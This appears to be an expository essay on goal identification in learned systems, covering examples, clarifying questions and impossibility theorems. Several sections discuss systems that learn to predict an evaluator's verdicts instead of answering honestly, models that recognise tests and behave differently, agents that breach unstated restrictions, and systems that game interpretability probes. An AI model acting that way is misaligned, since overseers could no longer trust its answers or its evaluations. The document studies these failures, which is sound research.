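In keys and chests, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The estimate compares the agent's performance with its own best score in a level, so if the agent has never scored well there, its estimated regret is low even if its true regret is high. This is most likely in the distinguishing levels, where chests are scarce and the agent rarely scores well by chance.

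The experiments also required distinguishing levels to be available. In the main runs, edits could move walls but not the cheese, so the program had no distinguishing levels to select if the original mix contained no levels with the cheese moved. When the researchers allowed edits that move the cheese, training succeeded even from a mix without distinguishing levels. The program must be able to produce a situation that reveals the unintended goal, but the designer doesn't have to know which unintended goal the agent might learn.

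Regret-based training also requires a correct reward in those situations. This is easy to specify when the goal is cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a reward function may be wrong in such unusual cases. The training would then amplify the error. Training Alice's assistant this way would require a simulator that includes evenings when restaurants are unsafe, and someone who knows what Alice wants on those evenings.

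### Keeping several rules until a label decides

Another approach gives the learner something closer to a version space. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, describes a method that first uses unlabelled examples from the new setting to find several different rules that fit the training labels, then uses a few labels from that setting to choose which rule to keep. The method performed substantially better than others on datasets that left the rule highly undetermined.

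This makes the number of labels needed small again, as in the theory, because k − 1 correct labels are enough to choose among k rules if each label is for an example on which the remaining rules disagree. However, the intended rule has to be among the k that the method found, and the unlabelled examples have to include some on which the rules disagree.

### Language models as learners

A language model can learn a rule from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In an early study, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon". The label might depend on whether the subject is an animal or on whether the place is outdoors, and the learner also has to find out which of two letters stands for each answer.

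After one example, only one version of each rule is still possible. If the two features vary independently, each further example has an even chance of distinguishing the rules, so an ideal learner needs three examples on average. With up to 20 examples, the best models, which had been trained on human feedback, identified the rule better than the human participants did. All the models did considerably worse than the ideal learner.

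People sometimes had their own preferences between rules. In one task, the label depended on whether a sentence contained a negation. Participants received no useful instruction and saw two examples that fit this rule and another equally well, yet they all chose negation.

The theorems also assume that a learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits an example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops this assumption. In its simplest case, two hypotheses give opposite answers in each of two situations. The learner misjudges a hypothesis's answer 10% of the time in one situation and 20% of the time in the other. A learner that made no such errors could identify the correct hypothesis from one example of either situation.

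The learner identifies the target for certain only if it correctly judges that the target fits and that the rival does not. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if the teacher shows the easier situation and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if she shows the harder one. Showing both raises the chance from 81% to 89% for a learner that picks the hypothesis that seems to fit the most examples. But it lowers the chance to 71% for a learner that discards a hypothesis after one apparent contradiction, since each extra example gives it another opportunity to discard the target by mistake.

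Telle and colleagues then taught GPT-5-nano, a small model set to reason as little as possible, which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 was the intended divisor. They first measured how often it erred in checking whether each of these divides each number up to 1,000. Then they taught it with single examples, each divisible by only one of the five. With examples that the model checked reliably, it almost always identified the divisor, and its error rate was always below 10%. With other examples, its error rate was often above 50% and sometimes 100%, although by the usual definition each example was enough to identify the divisor.

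When each lesson needed two numbers, one that the target divides and one that it doesn't, the model made more mistakes, and its reliability at checking rules predicted those mistakes less well. Larger models make almost no errors in this kind of arithmetic, so for them the problem would arise only with rules harder to check. The prompt also listed all five candidates, whereas in most real tasks a model first has to think of the intended rule.

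### Which questions language models choose

The same difficulty arises when a model chooses questions, since splitting the remaining possibilities evenly requires knowing what they are. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had models list a sample of possible answers before choosing a question. In a guessing game about animals, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five yes-or-no questions. A program then picked the question that split the list most evenly, and so had the highest expected information gain.

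With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this method found the right animal in fewer questions than directly asking the model for a good question. The advantage was much smaller with GPT-4o mini, a more capable model. Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities did worse than treating them as equally likely, because the animals it rated most likely were often not the ones the other player had in mind.

The researchers also applied the method to short programming tasks. The models could ask whether a proposed test case was correct or what the program should output for a given input. After four questions, the models wrote correct programs more often if they had chosen the questions by information gain. Asking for the output was more informative than asking for a yes or no, but it takes a person more effort to answer.

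The most informative question can be a poor choice if the model cannot use the answer. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) studied a learner that guesses rules about numbers. A language model proposes rules as short programs, and the learner updates their probabilities after every answer. Questions with the highest expected information gain worked well for compound rules and rules with exceptions. For simple rules, they did worse than asking about a number that the current best guess would accept, because answers about borderline cases led the model to propose programs that were invalid or too specific. The usual guarantees assume a fixed list of hypotheses, but here the questions affected which hypotheses the learner considered.

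### Whether they ask at all

To benefit from asking good questions, a model must notice when it needs to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, such as a question that asks for an amount without giving the year when the table covers two years. The model never asked for clarification with a plain prompt and always did when the prompt told it to ask first. When it could choose, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

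The researchers then trained the model, rewarding it for asking about ambiguous questions and penalizing it for not asking about them or for asking about clear ones. They also rewarded it when the reply it received made the correct answer more probable according to a separate, fixed copy of the model. After training, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

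Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of the trained model's requests were still unnecessary. The training also needed labels marking which questions were ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar result on another set of instructions. When instructions were incomplete, its trained agent asked first 85.6% of the time, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

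Larger agents that carry out tasks rarely ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks by making some of the information unclear or removing it. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four kinds of harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Across 20,160 runs, how often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In one harness, agents asked in 27% of the runs with unclear or missing information, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three.

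The results depended on which information was missing. Agents completed only 14% of tasks when the instructions left out the goal, compared with 77% when they had full instructions. When the instructions left out the restrictions on what agents were allowed to do, they still completed 78% of tasks, but they obeyed the restrictions in only 5% of runs and never did both in the same run. An agent without a goal has an obvious reason to stop and ask for one, but an agent that hasn't been told to stay out of a protected file can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing.

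Nobody answered the agents' requests in these runs, so the researchers estimated the effect of an answer by substituting results from runs where the same agent had full instructions. By this estimate, answers raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% on tasks with missing restrictions. Judging agents by rules that nobody told them is somewhat harsh, but Alice's assistant is in the same situation, with no instruction about pandemics and no reason to ask for one.

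### How many questions they need

Coding agents sometimes need very few questions. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming instructions, the most efficient model needed an average of 1.49 turns of dialogue to get the necessary clarifications. Models need more turns when several things are unclear at once, and in those cases they tend to stop asking too soon.

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much clarifying questions helped Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an agent, fulfil ambiguous requests for database queries. Each request had an average of 3.6 ambiguities, such as whether to rank products by sales or by profit. A second copy of the model played the user. The researchers kept only the requests that the agent could fulfil once it had every clarification, so a wrong answer mostly meant that it lacked information. With no questions, the agent was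 right 22.8% of the time. With unlimited questions, it was right 74.3% of the time but asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities on average.

When the researchers told the agent how many questions to ask, its accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. On average, only 4.8 of the ten questions were about the ambiguities the researchers had marked. Another 2.9 were about details that didn't matter, and 1.8 were ones the simulated user couldn't answer. Fewer than four questions would be enough if the agent got one full answer for each ambiguity.

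Planning the questions in advance did not solve the problem. The agent planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, often because it became confident after the first few replies. The researchers then kept the plan in a separate list and blocked the final answer until the agent had asked or deliberately dropped every question on it. This raised the share of ambiguities the agent asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%. Wrong answers with an unresolved ambiguity fell from 10.5% to 8.2% of cases.

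An agent can also answer correctly without asking, by making an assumption that happens to be right, so accuracy alone can overstate how well it identified what the user wanted. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, avoid this by using problems in which a known set of missing facts determines the answer. They record whether a model has collected enough facts to rule out every other answer, regardless of the answer it gives. They tested models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generation and smaller open models.

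In the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. The models solved the same problems when given all the missing facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask.

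A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions. For 12 of 14 models, conversations that began with an irrelevant question and then a useful one ended with enough information almost as often as those that began with a useful one. The gap was at most five percentage points. When more facts were missing, the number of turns a model would take predicted success better. In medical problems, where one finding determines which test is relevant next, asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when the model eventually collected every fact.

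### What tests of behaviour can establish

In all these experiments, researchers infer the goal from the network's behavior. If an agent skips the coin and runs to the end of the level, it is not pursuing the coin there. A single clear failure can therefore rule out the intended goal, if the agent was competent enough to achieve it. A success rules out only the alternative goals that would have led the agent to fail the same test.

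Seeing an agent fail does not fully reveal which unintended goal it has learned. Langosco and colleagues concluded that their agent had learned to move right, but they needed further experiments to distinguish this goal from running towards a tall wall, which would explain much of the same behaviour. Each such experiment compares explanations that someone has already thought of.

Random tests give weaker evidence. An agent that passes 256 random tests probably fails in at most about 1.2% of situations of the same kind, at 95% confidence. But a faulty copy from family D, which errs in one of 65,536 situations, would pass 256 different random tests 99.6% of the time. A regret-based search might find such a fault sooner if it could generate that situation and score it correctly.

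Tests can predict behaviour in similar situations. Brown and Young scored objects based on an agent's choices between some pairs, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the held-out pairs. All of those pairs came from the same kind of maze, so the result does not show that the scores would predict the agent's choices if they had different consequences.

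Friedl and colleagues describe the danger that a system learns to predict an evaluator's verdicts instead of being honest. A test marked by the same evaluator cannot reveal the difference. Højmark and colleagues were concerned that a language model might also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

A network may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to associate reward with a location. Tests of the agent's actions reveal only what the actor learned, so the researchers had to examine the critic's predictions separately.

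## Impossibility theorems for rich classes of goals

The counts in the earlier sections depend on a researcher being able to create new test cases and knowing the right answers to them. For example, if she doubts that a mouse has learned to follow the cheese, she can build another maze. The counts also depend on a class of goals that a reasonable number of examples can narrow down. Theorists have found three ways these counts can fail. A class can be so rich that no finite number of examples identifies a goal. Two goals can differ only in situations where nobody can supply the right answer. And a set of objectives can take too long to communicate, even when everyone cooperates.

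### Goals that no finite set of examples identifies

Suppose Alice accepts every price below some limit q, and q can be any fraction. Moran and colleagues use this class of limits to show that a small VC dimension does not guarantee finite teaching sets. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, because Alice never accepts a price and rejects a lower one, whatever her limit. Yet none of the limits has a finite teaching set.

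To prove this, take any finite list of correctly labelled prices, and let a be the highest price labelled yes. Since a is below q, the limit halfway between them accepts every price labelled yes. It also rejects every price labelled no, because those are all at least q. So this limit fits the whole list, as do infinitely many others between a and q. One example, q labelled no, rules out all the higher limits, but ruling out all the lower ones takes an infinite series of accepted prices that get arbitrarily close to q.

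In this case the failure does little harm. If Alice's limit is 30 euros and she has accepted 29.99, the remaining possible limits differ by at most a cent. The failure also disappears when prices have a fixed number of digits, as they do in any computer. A neural network whose parameters have fixed precision can represent only finitely many rules, so every goal it can learn has a finite teaching set. But a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each may represent as many as 2^16,000,000,000 rules, so finiteness alone doesn't guarantee that the teaching set is small enough to be practical.

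In other classes, the rivals that still fit the examples are far from the target. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, describes one that fits Alice's evenings. Suppose she wants video calls from some evening k onwards, with evenings numbered from 0. Two examples teach any such rule: a no on the evening before k and a yes on evening k. If the class also includes the rule that she never wants video calls, that rule has no finite teaching set, because after any number of evenings labelled no, a rule that switches on the next evening still fits. If she in fact never wants video calls, this rival is wrong on every evening from the switch onwards.

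### No general test for finite teaching dimension

Caro proves that no program can decide, for every class, whether its teaching dimension is finite, so designers have no general way to check this in advance. The result has a short proof that adapts his example of the switches.

For any computer program P, we can build a class that contains every switch "from evening k onwards", leaves out "never", and has one extra rule. The extra rule gives yes on evening n if P stops within n steps, and no otherwise. This is easy to compute, since for evening 1,000 we only need to run P for 1,000 steps and see whether it has stopped.

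If program P stops after 5,000 steps, the extra rule is the switch on evening 5,000, which is already in the class, and the teaching dimension is 2. If P never stops, the extra rule is "never", and the teaching dimension is infinite. A method that could always determine whether the teaching dimension is 2 or infinite could also determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

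Caro's main construction gives the same result for the VC dimension. Its rules can give any answers on numbers below the step at which P stops, but must answer no on all later numbers. If P stops after K steps, the teaching dimension and VC dimension both equal K, and otherwise both are infinite. Caro also shows that if a formal system strong enough for arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that certain classes have a finite teaching dimension, even though they do.

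These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all classes, but it is still possible to analyse a particular class, as in the proof about Alice's price limit.

### Goals that agree wherever anyone can check

Suppose two goals give the same answer in every situation that the teacher can label. Then every example fits both goals or neither, so no number of examples can rule out one without ruling out the other. A learner that assigns probabilities to goals has the same problem, because each answer multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. If it starts out giving the wrong goal 1,000 times the probability of the right one, that ratio will stay the same however many examples it sees.

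Friedl and colleagues apply this argument to systems that know more than the people who train them. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows represent causes and special nodes represent the system's decisions and reward. The developers cannot observe some of the variables, which are called latent. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather using reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences these measurements, but nobody records it. The system may be able to infer whether the sun shone, but the developers cannot check its answer, so their reward cannot depend directly on the sunshine.

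An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the system considers most probable given its observations. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones, but the evaluator would have to know the truth.

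The model therefore also includes the evaluator, who makes a best guess. The system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept. For the program that judges code, this simulator differs from an honest system only in the last row.

| Code | Correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
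|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has an obvious flaw | no | no | no | no |
| Has a subtle flaw | no | yes | no | yes |

If training includes code with subtle flaws, the simulator scores higher than the honest program. Suppose such code makes up 3% of the examples and the engineer always approves it. The honest program then scores 97% and the simulator 100%, so more examples from the same engineer only favor the simulator more strongly. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever the system can predict the evaluator's mistakes in training, every system that is optimal in training is dishonest. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the truth is then still the best prediction of the engineer's verdict.

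Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. The honest system and the simulator then earn the same reward in training, so a method that could return any system that behaves optimally in training could return the simulator.

The theorem counts a training method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, the method may return either. It therefore limits what developers can guarantee, but it doesn't give the probability of either outcome. If developers understood training better, the theorem might no longer apply to their method.

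Friedl and colleagues summarize the result as applying to any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, but the proof also assumes indifference. Gradient descent adjusts a network according to its behaviour, yet it favours some goals over others that earn the same reward, as the maze experiments showed. The model also assumes that developers and system share a set of variables, so a question about sunshine means the same to both.

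Developers can sometimes make a latent variable observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they couldn't check the inference until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Better testing tools could similarly let developers check inferences about code. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

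### How much people and systems have to tell each other

People may not have time to answer every question, even if they are able to. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how many messages N participants, some human and some AI, need to exchange before they agree on M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D situations. The participants start with different information and possibly different beliefs, and they update rationally on messages that are always truthful and received correctly. They agree on an objective when, with probability above 1 − δ, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other.

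The simplest case has two participants and one objective. Suppose the value of an evening is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. Only Alice knows x, how much she likes the company, and only the assistant knows y, how good the restaurant is. All values of x and y are equally likely. After they exchange messages, the assistant knows that x lies in some set A, and Alice knows that y lies in some set B. Each estimates the number they don't know as the mean of its set.

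For any particular x, their expectations are within ε of each other only if y falls in a certain interval of length 4ε. An exchange that ends with the set A therefore produces agreement in at most 4ε × (size of A) of all cases. When Alice sends a bit, she splits A into parts whose sizes add up to the old size. When the assistant sends a bit, it creates two exchanges with the same A. So if the assistant sends at most b bits, the sizes of A over all possible exchanges add up to at most 2^b, and agreement with probability 1 − δ requires

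2^b × 4ε ≥ 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the assistant must be able to send at least 5 bits, and by the same argument, so must Alice. Six bits each are enough.

Suppose there are M such objectives, each with its own pair of numbers, and the two want to agree on all of them at once with 95% probability. The same argument in M dimensions shows that Alice must provide about 4.6 bits per objective. For 65,536 objectives, that is about 304,000 yes-or-no answers, which would take her five weeks without a break at ten seconds each.

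Nayebi's bounds are more general. In the table, the prior distance ν measures how much the participants' initial beliefs differ. The last column omits constant factors and uses one objective, two participants, 65,536 situations, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.5.

| Exchange | Nayebi's bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any protocol, in the worst case | at least MN² log(1/ε) bits | 27 bits |
| Protocols that don't drive beliefs further apart | at least MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits | 29 bits |
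| Protocols whose messages shift the odds only gradually | at least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | 131,000 bits |
| Always sufficient for rational participants | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 512 million messages |

Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values in a system, and that developers should settle on a few. However, the communication required grows only linearly with the number of objectives, M, so it becomes prohibitive only when M is enormous, for example if each situation needs its own objective. Objectives that share the same underlying facts may also require much less communication than independent ones.

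The factor N² can arise only if the participants' initial beliefs differ. Nayebi's upper bound uses a theorem by Scott Aaronson about participants who start from the same beliefs. Under that theorem, if they communicate through a hub, the number of messages needed grows only in proportion to N, for fixed ε and δ.

The third bound, which grows with the number of situations, depends heavily on the restriction that each bit may change the odds between any two situations by at most a fixed factor. This excludes a plain statement such as "the restaurant is closed", which is certain in some situations and impossible in others. For two participants, the bound's other assumptions imply that no two situations look the same to both. If each stated what it knew, they could therefore identify the situation exactly with at most 32 bits in total (16 each), instead of 131,000.

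Nayebi also calculates that two participants with limited computing power could need a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long to reach even loose agreement. This is an upper bound for one protocol, and another may be far faster. His lower bound for participants that learn by sampling is more informative. If their beliefs differ only about an event of probability ν, they can need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference. If ν is one in a million, they need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

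Agreement in this model also doesn't ensure that the system will act on the scores it has agreed to.

### Accepting a small average error

A learner can avoid the infinite counts by settling for a goal that is nearly right. Alice's price limit has no finite teaching set, but random examples locate it well. After the learner sees m prices drawn at random, a limit that fits them can be wrong about more than 1% of prices only if no example fell in the 1% just below the true limit, or none in the 1% just above it. The chance of this is at most 2 × 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at 368 examples. A general theorem that Moran and colleagues cite, which covers every class with a VC dimension of 1, gives about 5,200 examples.

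The guarantee applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the examples. If those situations include no pandemic evenings, an assistant can be wrong about every such evening without raising its average error. Rare errors also add up with heavy use. A system that fails on one request in a million will fail 1,000 times a day if it handles a billion requests a day.

If the class contains every possible rule, allowing some errors barely reduces the number of examples needed. A learner that has to guess in unseen situations is right about half the time, so to be right in 99% of all situations, it must already have seen about 98% of them.

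### Limiting the goal to a list of situations

Another approach is to identify only how the system will behave in a stated set of deployment situations. Goals that agree on all of these situations then count as the same goal. Identifying the behavior in n situations never takes more than n labels, however rich the class of goals, and often takes fewer. If every restaurant charges whole euros, two examples determine everything that matters about Alice's limit.

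Nayebi recommends a version of this. Since nobody can cover a large space of situations evenly, he suggests concentrating tests on the parts where failures would be most dangerous, searching those parts adversarially, and setting a separate error allowance for each part.

Someone has to write the list, though, and in 2019 few people would have put a pandemic on it. To stay within the list, the system must also recognize when a situation falls outside it. This is difficult in Friedl and colleagues' weather example when the station's wind gauge jams and reports "no wind" every day. A report from a jammed gauge can look exactly like a report from a calm day, so a list of permitted reports would not exclude it.

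Restricting a system to situations that people can judge also makes it less useful. A program that only assesses code an engineer could have checked herself may save her time, but it cannot find the flaws she would miss.

### Relying on a preference for simple goals

Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a training method that reliably favours honest systems over simulators. A preference for simple goals might have this effect if honesty is simpler.

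It is unclear whether a simulator or an honest system is more complicated. Both need a model of the code, but the simulator also needs a model of the engineer, while the honest system needs a way to turn what it has learned about code into correct answers to the engineer's questions, including answers nobody has checked. A system trained on a great deal of human writing may already predict people's judgments well, in which case imitating the engineer would take little more.

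A small difference in complexity can make one goal far likelier than another. If a learner halves a goal's starting probability for every extra bit in its description, and the simulator's description is 10 bits shorter than the intended goal's, the learner assigns the simulator 1,024 times the probability. No example that the engineer labels correctly will change that ratio. A developer who relies on simplicity therefore has to know how the system measures simplicity, and cannot learn this from the labels.

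The preference also has to outweigh any wrong labels. If the engineer approves subtly flawed code in 3% of 10,000 examples, 300 examples count against the honest system. A preference strong enough to outweigh those 300 could also outweigh 300 correct examples of a real exception to a simple rule.

### Continuing to ask after deployment

A system that keeps learning doesn't have to identify the goal beforehand, so the relevant count is how many mistakes it makes along the way. Suppose prices run from 1 to 1,000 whole euros, and the assistant predicts Alice's answer by a majority vote of the price limits consistent with her earlier answers. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those limits, so the assistant makes at most 9 mistakes. If prices can be any fraction, there is no maximum, because there is always another price between the highest she has accepted and the lowest she has rejected,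 and an unlucky series of prices can make the assistant wrong every time.

The number of mistakes can also be small when the teaching dimension is infinite. In Caro's class of switches, an assistant that assumes Alice doesn't want video calls until it learns otherwise makes one mistake if she switches and none if she never does. Teaching it in advance that she never switches would take infinitely many examples.

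It makes its one mistake on the first evening of the pandemic. That may be acceptable for a dinner reservation, which Alice can cancel, but a low count of mistakes offers little protection when a mistake cannot be undone. Learning after deployment also requires someone to notice the mistakes, so it would not correct the simulator, whose errors the engineer cannot see.

### Examining the system's internals

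Two systems that behave identically in every checkable situation may still arrive at their answers differently. In Friedl and colleagues' setting, developers can reward only what they observe, which does not include the system's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could provide feedback using interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal workings. For example, a researcher might find a component in the code-judging program that predicts the engineer's verdict, and show that the program's answers depend on it. She could then recognize a simulator without having a correct label for any subtly flawed code.

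Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can read goals from a network in this way. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can implement the same goal differently, so there may be no common pattern to find. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow.

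Researchers tested the idea by training up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks to measure accuracy reliably, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

People who study internals can reasonably reply that the information must be in the weights, because the weights determine everything a network does. If the two tasks call for different answers, running a network on a few examples from each would reveal which one it had learned. The experiment is therefore evidence against only one way of reading weights. Interpretability researchers often examine activations, the values that a network computes as it processes an input. They can also study a single network in depth, which doesn't require a pattern that all networks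 share, and change a component to see whether the answers change. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goals can be useful in suitable settings, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

The labels pose a harder problem. To find where a network represents "this code is correct", a researcher would typically train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on code whose correctness she knows. If she knows it only because the engineer could judge it, then "correct" and "the engineer would approve" match on every example, and the probe may detect either one. Experiments that alter components don't depend on these labels in the same way. Researchers can also practise on networks in which they have planted a goal, but they then have to show that their methods work on networks whose goal nobody planted. If developers reward a system according to the probe's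 readings, the system can learn to produce favourable readings, just as it can learn to win the engineer's approval.
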